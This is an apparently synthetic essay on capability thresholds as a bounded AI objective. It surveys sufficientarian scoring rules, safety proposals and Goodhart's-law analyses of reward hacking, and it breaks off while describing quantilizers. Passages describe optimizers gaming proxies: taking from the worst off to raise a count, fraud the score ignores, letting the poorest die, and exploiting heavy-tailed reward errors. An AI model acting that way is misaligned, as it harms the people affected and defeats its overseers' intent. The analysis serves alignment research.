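# Capability Thresholds as a Bounded Target for AI

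## What a list of minimum capabilities asks for

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed it into a theory of justice. Both look at what each person is actually able to do and be, whereas older approaches looked at income or reported satisfaction. Nussbaum's theory lists ten central capabilities, each with a threshold, which is the minimum level that every society owes every member.

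Such a list could also serve as the goal of an AI system. AI developers mostly aim instead for a system that satisfies people's preferences as far as it can. That goal has no natural end, since some outcome that people would like a little better is nearly always available, and a powerful system might go to great lengths to achieve it. A minimum, by contrast, is a level people can reach. It is hard to say how much safety this adds, partly because "everyone should have the minimum" can mean several different things when a machine has to act on it.

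### Capability and functioning

The central distinction in the capability approach is between functionings, which are things a person actually does or is, and capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be those things. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She lacks the capability to vote because the legal right alone doesn't give her a real opportunity. A woman who lives close to a polling station and decides to stay at home has the capability, even though she doesn't vote either.

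In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) splits a capability into two parts. One part lies in the person and includes the skills, health and confidence that schooling and care develop, while the other lies in the person's surroundings. People lack the capability for political debate if their country teaches them to argue about politics but punishes those who do, or if it allows free speech but leaves children unschooled. Her minimum covers both parts. She also wants governments to aim at capabilities and leave functionings to the people concerned, so a health policy should make good health possible without forcing anyone to live healthily. She makes exceptions for children, for whom she accepts compulsory schooling, and for respectful treatment, which she thinks a government must give to everyone, including people who would trade it away.

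### The list, and Sen's objection to having one

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, in brief, are:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violence (at home as well), and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education behind it and freedom of expression and worship around it.
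5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and having the standing of an equal among them.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

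She bases the minimum on human dignity. A society, however rich, wrongs people if it leaves them in conditions that don't give them a life worthy of their dignity. She concedes that dignity is a vague idea on its own, but it distinguishes her view from one based on satisfaction. She points out that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be quite satisfied without an education, yet the court cases that opened public schools to them relied on dignity at crucial points. Each item on the list needs an argument of this sort. For play, perhaps the item readers are most likely to doubt, she cites women who work a full day, then do all the housework and caring at home, and lose health, friendships and political life as a result.

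The minimum applies to each person separately. Nussbaum considers it a failure of justice when some members of a family or nation fall below the line, even if the group does well on average. A surplus of one capability also cannot make up for a lack of another, so a well-fed, comfortable person whose government suppresses her religion still has a claim against that government. When a society cannot secure two capabilities at once, Nussbaum calls the choice between them tragic. She leaves each nation to set the exact levels. Ratti and Graves (2025), who apply her list to medical AI in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, remark that it is not clear what the threshold is.

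Sen names capabilities that matter, among them nourishment, freedom from disease, mobility, education and a part in public life, but he rejects a single canonical list that theorists fix in advance. *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) likens a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen explains that he cannot see how to choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for, and he thinks a list from pure theory takes away a decision that belongs to public discussion.

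Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, answers that freedom in general is too vague a goal because freedoms conflict. A factory's freedom to pollute, for example, limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. Anyone who wants to promote capabilities must therefore choose which ones count, and she prefers to do so openly, in a list that others can contest and revise. Her position is closer to Sen's than it first appears, since both want public argument, but Nussbaum thinks that argument needs a definite proposal. The designer of an AI goal cannot leave the list open as Sen does, because the system needs some list before it can act. Sen's worry then becomes a practical one about who can change the list afterwards.

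### Preference maximization, the usual alternative

Preference maximization means choosing whatever one expects to best satisfy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) describes it as the dominant approach in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers fit a numerical score to these choices, then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

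The fitting step needs a theory of how choices relate to preferences. In the most common one, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value to that person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best available option. Under this theory, people are noisy maximizers, and the score estimates what they are maximizing.

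There are two arguments for using a list of minimum capabilities instead of preferences. First, people in bad conditions often lower their expectations to match, so an AI that gives them what they now prefer may leave them in those conditions. Second, an AI that deals with people every day can shape what they want and then satisfy preferences it helped create.

In an example from Nussbaum, motorcyclists might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. A system that weighed preferences by willingness to pay would protect the motorcyclists' right first. Nussbaum considers voting an entitlement, but not riding without a helmet, regardless of what people would pay for either.

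A list does not remove the problem entirely. Ratti and Graves argue that AI tools affect which options people see as open to them, so a system that measured capabilities by asking people what they feel able to do would be subject to much the same distortion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the doubts about preferences but would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

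### Turning the list into a goal

The goal "bring everyone up to the minimum" defines when an agent has finished. Before then, the agent may have to choose between outcomes that each leave someone below the minimum, so it also needs a ranking of those outcomes. The formal literature on sufficientarianism, the family of views on which justice requires that everyone have enough, includes several such rankings.

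On the strictest reading, an outcome passes if every person is at or above every minimum, and fails otherwise. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) starts from this yes-or-no judgement and regards it as the common core of sufficientarian views. The judgement gives very little guidance for action because it ranks all failures equally. An outcome where one person falls slightly short of one minimum ranks no better than a famine.

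A count target ranks outcomes by how many people have enough. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) defines this ranking precisely. Let S be the set of sufficient bundles of goods. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if and only if at least as many people have a bundle in S under x as under y. In one version, S contains every bundle that reaches a fixed minimum of each good, so extra water cannot make up for missing food. Nussbaum says something similar about capabilities. A designer could also count person-capability pairs, so that someone with nine of the ten capabilities would add nine to the score instead of nothing.

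A shortfall target measures how far people are below a threshold. For a person at level x and a threshold t, the shortfall is t − x if x is below t, and zero otherwise. The agent tries to minimize the sum of the shortfalls, or the sum of the shortfalls raised to some power. Economists use this family of measures for poverty. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, trace it to their 1984 paper. They apply it to income and divide each gap by the poverty line. According to the World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the measure is the share of people who are poor when the power is 0, the average gap when it is 1, and the average squared gap when it is 2. As the power grows, the largest gaps dominate the measure.

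In the last form, the floor constraint, the agent must keep everyone at or above the thresholds while it maximizes something else, such as total preference satisfaction.

Suppose now that there is one capability with a threshold of 10, that three people stand at 4, 9 and 15, and that an agent has three units to give out. Some of its options are these:

| Units given to each person | Levels afterwards | People at 10 or above | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
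| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 4, 9, 15 | 1 | 7 | 37 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 7, 9, 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 6, 10, 15 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 4, 10, 17 | 2 | 6 | 36 |

Under the count target, one unit has to go to the second person. The other two units cannot lift the first person to 10, so they make no difference to the score, and the agent might as well give them to the third person, who already has 15, or throw them away. Under the total shortfall, any split between the first two people brings the score from 7 to 4, provided that it does not take the second person past 10. Squaring the shortfalls breaks that tie in favour of the worst off. Giving all three units to the first person scores 10, while giving two to the first and one to the second scores 16. A rule that compares the worst-off person first gives the same result here.

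Bringing everyone to 10 takes seven units, but the agent has only three. All four rows therefore fail the requirement that every threshold be met, so that requirement ranks them equally. The floor constraint has no solution until the designer adds a rule for such cases. If the agent had twenty units, seven would be enough to meet every threshold. The other thirteen would add nothing under the count and shortfall targets, but under a floor constraint the agent would use them to keep maximizing its objective.

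A worse feature of the count target is that an agent with nothing to give out can still improve its score by taking from the worst off. If it moves one unit from the person at 4 to the person at 9, the count rises from one to two, while the total shortfall stays at 7 and the sum of squared shortfalls rises from 37 to 49. Such cases probably explain much of the hostility to counting. Basili and colleagues report that many writers, including some committed sufficientarians, reject the count as a guide to policy.

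With more than one capability, the shortfall target requires adding gaps of different kinds, such as a gap in health and a gap in education. Dividing each gap by its threshold makes this possible, but the sum then treats being a tenth short on health as equivalent to being a tenth short on education. Basili and colleagues instead divide each capability into levels and count how many levels a person is below the threshold, which gives a level of one capability the same weight as a level of any other. Nussbaum denies that capabilities trade off in this way. Counting the people who have all ten minimums avoids weighing capabilities against each other, but the count doesn't change when someone improves and is still below a minimum. It is hard to see how a designer could avoid both problems.

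One part of Nussbaum's list does not fit these forms easily, because they measure each person's level independently of anyone else's. For voting rights and religious freedom, she holds that only equality is adequate, since half a vote for women would be an insult even if it carried a great deal of power. Whether a person has enough then depends on what others have, so a designer would have to write the comparison into the capability itself ("an equal vote") before setting a threshold on it.

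### Three meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded" can describe a goal that an agent can meet in full, an agent that limits its effort, or an agent that limits its side effects. These properties are independent, so calling a goal of this kind bounded does not by itself show that it is safer.

A list of minimums gives an agent a goal it can meet in full, at least on the count and shortfall targets. Once everyone is at 10, no outcome scores higher. A floor constraint lacks this property whenever the other quantity can grow without limit. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, a conference talk, Nussbaum (2015) calls her list's demands difficult but not impossible and says that no nation fully meets them. An agent that took on the list today would therefore start with large shortfalls, and until it had removed them it would be minimizing a quantity, much as other optimizers do. It might also have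 to keep people above the minimums. Nussbaum takes up the idea of capability security from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, which requires that people be able to count on a capability in the future. An agent that had to guarantee this would never finish, because there would always be something left to guard against.

Limited effort concerns how an agent chooses. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Someone who rents the first decent flat she finds is satisficing, even if she would always prefer a better one. Conversely, an agent whose goal is only to get three people to 10 could use enormous resources to make sure it has succeeded.

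The score leaves out most side effects that occur above the line. Poverty statisticians do this deliberately. A handbook chapter from the UN Statistics Division includes the focus axiom among its principles, which says that changes among better-off people should not affect measured poverty. In the example, the agent could take five units from the person at 15 without lowering the score. With its own three units, it would then have the eight needed to bring everyone to 10. Many people would call that fair taxation, but the score would be the same if the agent had taken the units by fraud. Sen makes a related point about capabilities in general, that they describe people's opportunities but not the fairness of the process. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so a planner who cared only about an equal capability to live long could argue for giving women less medical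 attention. The list counts side effects that push a person below a minimum, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid others.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All of this assumes that the agent can see people's capability levels. In practice it works from a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people care about, and capabilities are unusually hard to measure because an unused opportunity leaves little trace. Nussbaum admits that observers mostly have to infer a capability from the functioning, and she does so herself when she takes high political participation in the Indian state of Gujarat as a sign that people there are able to take part. This inference can fail badly. Sen observes that when Gandhi fasted in protest during India's struggle for independence, he was no different from a famine victim on any measure of nourishment, although he could have chosen to eat.

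Errors like this matter more when an agent acts on the measure. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it strongly. If a designer uses turnout as the proxy for the capability to vote and sets the threshold at 80 per cent, an agent could pass it by building polling stations and running buses to them, or by recommending compulsory voting with heavy fines, which might well be cheaper. Nussbaum gives the example of the American Amish, who support the right to vote but believe it is wrong for them to use it. Compulsory voting would take away their freedom to abstain, yet they would still be counted as successes.

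## Proposals to give an AI a set of minimums

Several proposals come close to giving an AI a list like Nussbaum's. The one that uses her list directly treats it as a set of limits on what an AI may do to people, not as a goal.

### Limits on what an AI may do to a person

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build a formal model of how an AI system changes the lives open to someone. In their model, how a person can live depends on the resources she can get, her own characteristics (such as eyesight or the ability to read), and the society around her, including its libraries, buses and customs. The way she uses her resources determines which combination of functionings she achieves, which they call b. The set Q contains every combination she could achieve, and so represents the lives she could lead.

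They then rate each of these lives by the access it gives her to the fundamental capabilities. With Nussbaum's ten, the rating r(b) is a list of ten numbers. The threshold vector θ is a second list of ten numbers, which gives the minimum acceptable level of each capability. Q* is the set of lives that meet every minimum at once:

Q* = { b in Q such that r(b) ≥ θ for every capability }

London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a Q* that contains at least one life. Condition 1 therefore requires that if a person's Q* contains at least one life before an interaction with an AI system, it still contains at least one afterwards. An interaction is anything that changes her resources, her characteristics or her social conditions, so the condition also protects people who never use the system, such as a job-seeker whose application a screening program filters out. Because the condition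 concerns the lives open to a person and not the one she picks, a voluntary fast like Gandhi's would not, in principle, violate it.

The threshold depends only on the person's characteristics. Rich and poor societies therefore owe their members the same minimums, whereas Nussbaum lets each nation set its own levels. London and Heidari let the threshold vary with the person's characteristics because someone with a profound disability may be unable to gain as much control over her environment, for example, as other people can. If the threshold were the same for everyone, her Q* would be empty whatever anyone did, and Condition 1 would not protect her.

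However, a machine that applied this literally might meet a person's threshold even after leaving her severely disabled. The threshold, θ, depends on her characteristics, which an interaction can change. If the machine recalculated θ after the interaction, her disability would lower the standard she was owed. A designer would have to hold θ at its value from before the interaction.

Suppose a son who worries about his elderly mother installs a device in her home that reports to him what she does. Her Q* shrinks, because it no longer contains a life in which she has visitors without his knowing. But the device passes Condition 1 if she still has some way to live above every minimum. London and Heidari call the condition "relatively weak", since Q* may shrink a great deal as long as it doesn't become empty. They accept this partly because people can reasonably give up some options in return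 for a benefit, and partly because they have a second condition.

Condition 2 concerns the person's own considered values. Before the interaction, one or more of the lives open to her are best by those values, meaning that no other available life is better. For each of these, she must still have a life open to her afterwards that is at least as good. If the mother values her privacy more than her safety, the device fails Condition 2, and London and Heidari would call it unjustified paternalism. In this example, the thresholds do little to protect her. Her protection comes from her own values, which an AI would have to learn, and it would face much the same difficulties as in learning preferences.

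Condition 1 tests whether an interaction is permissible, so an AI that does nothing passes it. It also doesn't apply to anyone whose Q* is already empty. For these people, London and Heidari add only that the interaction must not further reduce their access to basic capabilities. If Nussbaum is right that no nation fully meets her list, a great many people are in this position. London and Heidari count lifting someone over a threshold as the most significant kind of benefit, but they treat it as praiseworthy rather than required and leave open whom an AI should help first.

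Their model also evaluates each interaction separately. Each interaction in a long series could remove a few options and pass, and only the one that removed the last option would fail. This matters less if people use the conditions to think through a product before building it, as London and Heidari intend. They say explicitly that they don't intend anyone to automate compliance with the criteria, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries. They suggest that systems that respect the conditions would be less likely to cause harm, including catastrophic harm. They support this with examples and leave empirical work for later.

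### Enough conditions to rule out a catastrophe

Writing down a threshold for every part of a decent life is hard. In the December 2022 post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) conjectured that a much shorter list might be enough if its only purpose were to prevent disaster. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). It is part of a larger plan in which people would use AI tools to build a model of the world that they could understand, and a checking program would have to prove mathematically that an AI's policy was safe in that model before anyone deployed it.

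The checker needs a definition of safety. According to the hypothesis, people can write one as a set of features, each of which scores a possible course of events over a finite period. No score can rise above zero. If all the scores are close to zero, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe. Technology within reach can very probably achieve such scores. Each score resembles a shortfall written as a negative number. The finite period is also useful, because the agent has to keep the scores near zero only until the period ends.

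Dalrymple points out that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, the conditions could be far weaker than everything humanity values but still stronger than "don't kill everyone". He is optimistic largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, which are formal descriptions of what separates a person, or any other system, from its surroundings. He expects conditions about boundaries to cover deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. In Nussbaum's terms, these conditions would protect bodily integrity much better than bodily health.

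The plan comes closest to a list of minimums in an answer in the comments below davidad's post. It describes a property that would limit the worst outcomes and also secure a "baseline minimum of good things", for example that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. Unlike Nussbaum's baseline, this one would let a destitute person stay destitute.

Among the policies that meet these minimum conditions, the AI would still try to choose one that satisfies preferences. One component of the plan calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a compromise, where no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another.

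The post gives reasons for optimism but doesn't list the features or prove that any list would be sufficient. One commenter pointed out that a system clever enough to find an acceptable policy would also put adversarial pressure on the proof. It would search an enormous number of policies for one that passes, and some would pass only because the model of the world was wrong.

In 2024, Dalrymple marked the post as largely outdated. By then he had started a similar research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recounts the programme's original thesis that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has since shifted its focus to general tools for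 mathematical assurance and to cybersecurity. Guarantees about software fall far short of a guarantee that humanity survives, so this work probably won't settle the hypothesis soon.

### Minimums as a goal, with ceilings as well

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest thresholds for an AI to achieve. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy countries, and they take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. The Doughnut's inner ring is a social foundation, a set of minimums for needs such as health, education and access to energy. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling, which limits pressures on the planet such as climate change, water use and nutrient pollution. The aim is to get everyone above the foundation while keeping the total pressure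 below the ceiling.

They call this satisficing, but their definition is more demanding than Simon's. An agent satisfices when it meets several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, and doesn't pursue any single objective to an extreme. They add that this is more than stopping once the minimums are met. The clause about extremes seems to restrict how the agent behaves as well as what it aims for, but a designer would still need to know where an extreme begins.

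A floor limits how badly off people may be, but it doesn't limit the resources an agent uses to get them to that level. A ceiling on energy use would stop the agent at a fixed point, even if more energy could make its success slightly more certain. O'Neill and colleagues apply ceilings to AI itself, with caps on computation and on data centres' energy use. They don't trust efficiency gains to limit resource use because of the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more, so its resource use may not fall unless it is capped.

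A ceiling helps only with what it measures, so no planetary boundary would stop an AI from deceiving people or taking power from them. The agent would also start far outside the Doughnut. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries and that billions of people can't meet their essential needs. The agent would therefore have to reduce shortfalls and overshoots together. They cite research suggesting that this is possible if societies substantially change how they supply what people need.

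The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter into them, including people. In a short argument for safety, O'Neill and colleagues say they find it harder to imagine such an outcome from an AI tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one told to maximize GDP. They don't test this claim, and GDP maximization is an easy alternative to improve on. They don't compare the Doughnut goal with preference maximization. The Doughnut goal could also lead to a terrible outcome if the agent measured each shortfall as a share of the people then alive, because it could then reduce both the shortfalls and the pressure on the planet by letting the poorest people die.

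O'Neill and colleagues chart one hypothetical scenario, in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, and eases the pressure from land conversion and nutrient pollution, but worsens employment, equality, social cohesion, climate change and water use. Separate thresholds show these losses, which a single total could hide. That is a good reason for people to use the Doughnut to judge AI's effects on the world, but a weaker reason to give it to an autonomous agent as a target. O'Neill and colleagues also prefer specialized AI tools to agents.

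### A floor inside a preference maximizer

A designer can also keep preference maximization and add a floor for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect of such floors in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They treat alignment as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Their floors apply to welfare, defined as how well the AI's choices satisfy a person's preferences compared with choosing between two options at random. Someone with a welfare of zero is as well off as under random choice.

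The main assumption is that each person values an option by adding up its features, with weights that differ from person to person. A single vector can then summarize everything a model does across the queries it will receive, and each person's welfare is a linear function of that vector. The vectors that a model can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. A floor excludes the vectors that leave anyone's welfare too low. Finding the highest total welfare among the remaining vectors is a linear program, which standard methods can solve.

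Let Uₙ be the welfare of person n, wₙ the weight that the designer gives that person, and bₙ the person's floor. The AI then has to:

maximize Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every n

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if any solution meets all the floors, the best such solution also maximizes the weighted sum Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ without the floors as constraints. The extra weight ηₙ is never negative, and it can be positive only for people who end up exactly at their floor.

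For example, ten people with equal weights of 1 might disagree about how a model should answer one kind of request. Always giving answer A, rather than tossing a coin, is worth 1 to each of nine people and −4 to the tenth.

| Floor for everyone | How often the model gives answer A | Welfare of each of the nine | Welfare of the tenth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1 | −4 | 5 |
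| −2 | 75% | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 62.5% | 0.25 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a floor of −2, the tenth person's extra weight is 1.25, for a full weight of 2.25. A loss of 4 then counts as 9, which cancels the gains of the other nine. Raising the floor by one unit, from −2 to −1, lowers the total by an amount equal to the extra weight, 1.25. With a floor of zero, one person's objection leaves the model tossing a coin, and no model can meet a floor above zero. To avoid impossible floors, a designer can use the highest level that everyone can reach at once, one of the options Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss.

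The example also shows that the weights can't fully replace the floor. At a weight of 2.25, the weighted total is zero for every mixture of the two answers, so it gives no reason to choose 75 per cent. At a slightly lower weight the model would always give answer A, and at a slightly higher one it would always give the other answer. Even so, an AI with floors of this kind is a preference maximizer that gives extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall too low. Its floors also reflect any flaws in the preferences, so the floors of people who expect little will protect only what they expect.

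Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated the effect of floors on real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who had compared pairs of answers from language models. Some of these people had negative welfare when the model maximized total welfare, and so did some under standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, as the mathematics guarantees, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from keeping a small number of people at their floor, like the tenth person in the example.

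The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not train a language model to respect the floors. On this dataset, the estimates correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the choices not used for fitting, so a person could be below the floor even when the estimates place them above it. The researchers leave open who should set the floors, which they consider a question of governance.

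*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) provides some evidence against merging a minimum into a single score. It multiplies measures of agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so that a very low value on one lowers the whole product. In a simulated economy, learning agents still learned to score well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which defeats the purpose of the measure. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs its own floor, enforced separately from the score. The simulation had only three agents, so it suggests that combined scores can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

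Of the four main proposals, only the Doughnut gives an AI thresholds to reach. In the other three, the thresholds restrict how an AI pursues a separate goal, which in two of them is still to satisfy preferences.

| Proposal | Constraint or goal | Floors or ceilings | What the AI maximizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London and Heidari | Constraint on each interaction | Floors on capabilities | Nothing specified |
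| davidad | Constraint on the AI's policy | Limits on harm, perhaps with a floor on resources | Stakeholders' preferences, through a bargain |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Goal | Social floors and ecological ceilings | Nothing |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Constraint on a maximizer | Floors on each person's welfare | Weighted total of preference satisfaction |

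## Whether a threshold weakens Goodhart's law

All of these proposals depend on measurements of capabilities, harm or welfare, and those measurements contain errors. An AI that stops at "good enough" might exploit the errors less than one that keeps going. This depends mainly on how large the errors are among the highest-scoring options. If they are moderate, an AI achieves more by maximizing the flawed score than by settling for a threshold. If a few of them are enormous, maximizing may achieve nothing, and a well-placed threshold preserves much of the value.

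### Moderate errors

Suppose an AI has to choose one of 1,000 options. Each option has a true value V, which the AI can't see, and a proxy U, which it can. The proxy is the true value plus an error X:

U = V + X

V and X are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option picked at random therefore has an expected true value of 0.

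Now suppose the AI finds an option with a proxy of u. Because V and X have the same distribution, neither is likelier to have contributed more to the total. On average each contributes half:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The variance of U is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the top option a proxy of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. That true value is far better than average but only half the proxy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

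A threshold agent might instead accept any option at least one standard deviation above the mean and pick one at random. About 159 of the 1,000 options pass. Their average proxy is about 2.2, so their average true value is about 1.1, less than half of what the maximizer gets. The threshold agent is also more likely to choose an option that is worse than average, with a chance of about 8 per cent compared with about one in a thousand for the maximizer.

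The agent sees only the proxy, so an option that passes the threshold may still fall below the minimum in true value. This matters even to someone who cares only about minimums and might not mind losing value above them. If justice requires a true value of at least 1, the top-scoring option provides it about 96 per cent of the time, while a random option that passed the threshold does so about 54 per cent of the time.

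The factor of one half comes from giving value and error the same variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the general factor for normal distributions. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, the expected true value is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the proxy. For example, if the true value has variance 1 and the error is independent with variance 4, an option's expected true value is a fifth of its score. Among very high scorers, the proxy is nearly useless for telling which option is best, because their scores are close together. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the expected true value still rises with the score.

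When errors are of this kind, better measurement helps more than a threshold. Averaging four independent measurements of each option cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the top option's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As developers average more reward models (the models that score answers), the gap between the trained model's results and those of an error-free score shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models.

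### A few enormous errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If errors are normally distributed, a proxy score of 20 most likely comes from a true value near 10 and an error near 10, because two large values are far more likely than one gigantic one. With heavy-tailed errors, the same score most likely comes from an ordinary true value and one gigantic error.

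*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the average true value of all options with a proxy of at least t, as t grows. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to the average over all options, so the selection achieves nothing. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

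To see how heavy-tailed errors affect a threshold, suppose ten of the 1,000 options have them, with a typical size of 100 in either direction. The other 990 still have standard normal errors.

| How the agent chooses | Average true value, all errors normal | Average true value, ten errors heavy-tailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from all options | 0 | 0 |
| At random from those with a proxy of 1.41 or more | 1.1 | 1.0 |
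| At random from those with a proxy of 3 or more | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| At random from those with a proxy of 4 or more | 2.2 (if any pass) | 0.7 |
| At random from those with a proxy of 10 or more | Practically none pass | 0 |
| The highest proxy | 2.3 | 0 |

With the ten faulty options present, the maximizer almost always picks one of them. At the lowest threshold, the threshold agent rarely does, because about five faulty options pass along with about 157 sound ones. This advantage disappears as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 10 the agent does no better than the maximizer. Kwa and colleagues remark in a footnote that their calculation could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. The catastrophe they describe therefore also applies to a satisficer with a very high threshold.

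Using a threshold is better than picking the top-scoring option when that option has a lower expected true value than the average option that passes. This can happen only if expected value falls as the score rises somewhere above the threshold. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The quality of the chosen answer can fall as n grows only if expected quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

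They also work out which errors have this effect when the true value has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the true value of the chosen answer approaches the best possible value as n grows. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially, it levels off above the average, so stopping early at a threshold would gain nothing. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

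Even without heavy tails, errors can cause trouble if their spread depends on an option's true value. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normal but vary most for the worst options, the maximizer can do worse than random choice, because the highest scores eventually come from the options whose errors vary most. An agent choosing between aid programmes would face this problem if the worst programmes kept the least reliable records. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every true value. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get no error. The expected true value still falls to 0 as the required score rises.

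*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper traces the difference to the tail of the error between the proxy and the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that the relationship between the error and the true value also matters. In one of their examples, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and the true value falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a designer can't judge the danger by the tail alone.

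Two studies give some evidence of how common the harmful cases are. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, and took this as a sign that the errors were light-tailed too. Gui and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of the answers for 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the six involved a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, the same family and size as one that Kwa and colleagues had tested. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers with this model produced a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. The spread of the high scores did little to predict such failures, so examining scores without checking whether the answers are correct probably isn't enough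 to detect them.

Thresholds sacrifice the most when the true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues mention an AI that trades stocks, where a few huge gains or losses can matter more than everything else. Capping the AI's reward removes its incentive to pursue those gains or avoid those losses. A list of minimum capabilities avoids part of this problem because gains above the minimum don't count, but huge losses still matter.

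### Quantilizers

A threshold on the score protects an agent only if it chooses among the acceptable options more or less at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built an agent around this idea and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper*, a post introducing Taylor's work, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. The agent works as follows:

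1. Start from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a competent person might do, with a probability for each action.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by probability. For q = 0.01, this is the top 1 per cent.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

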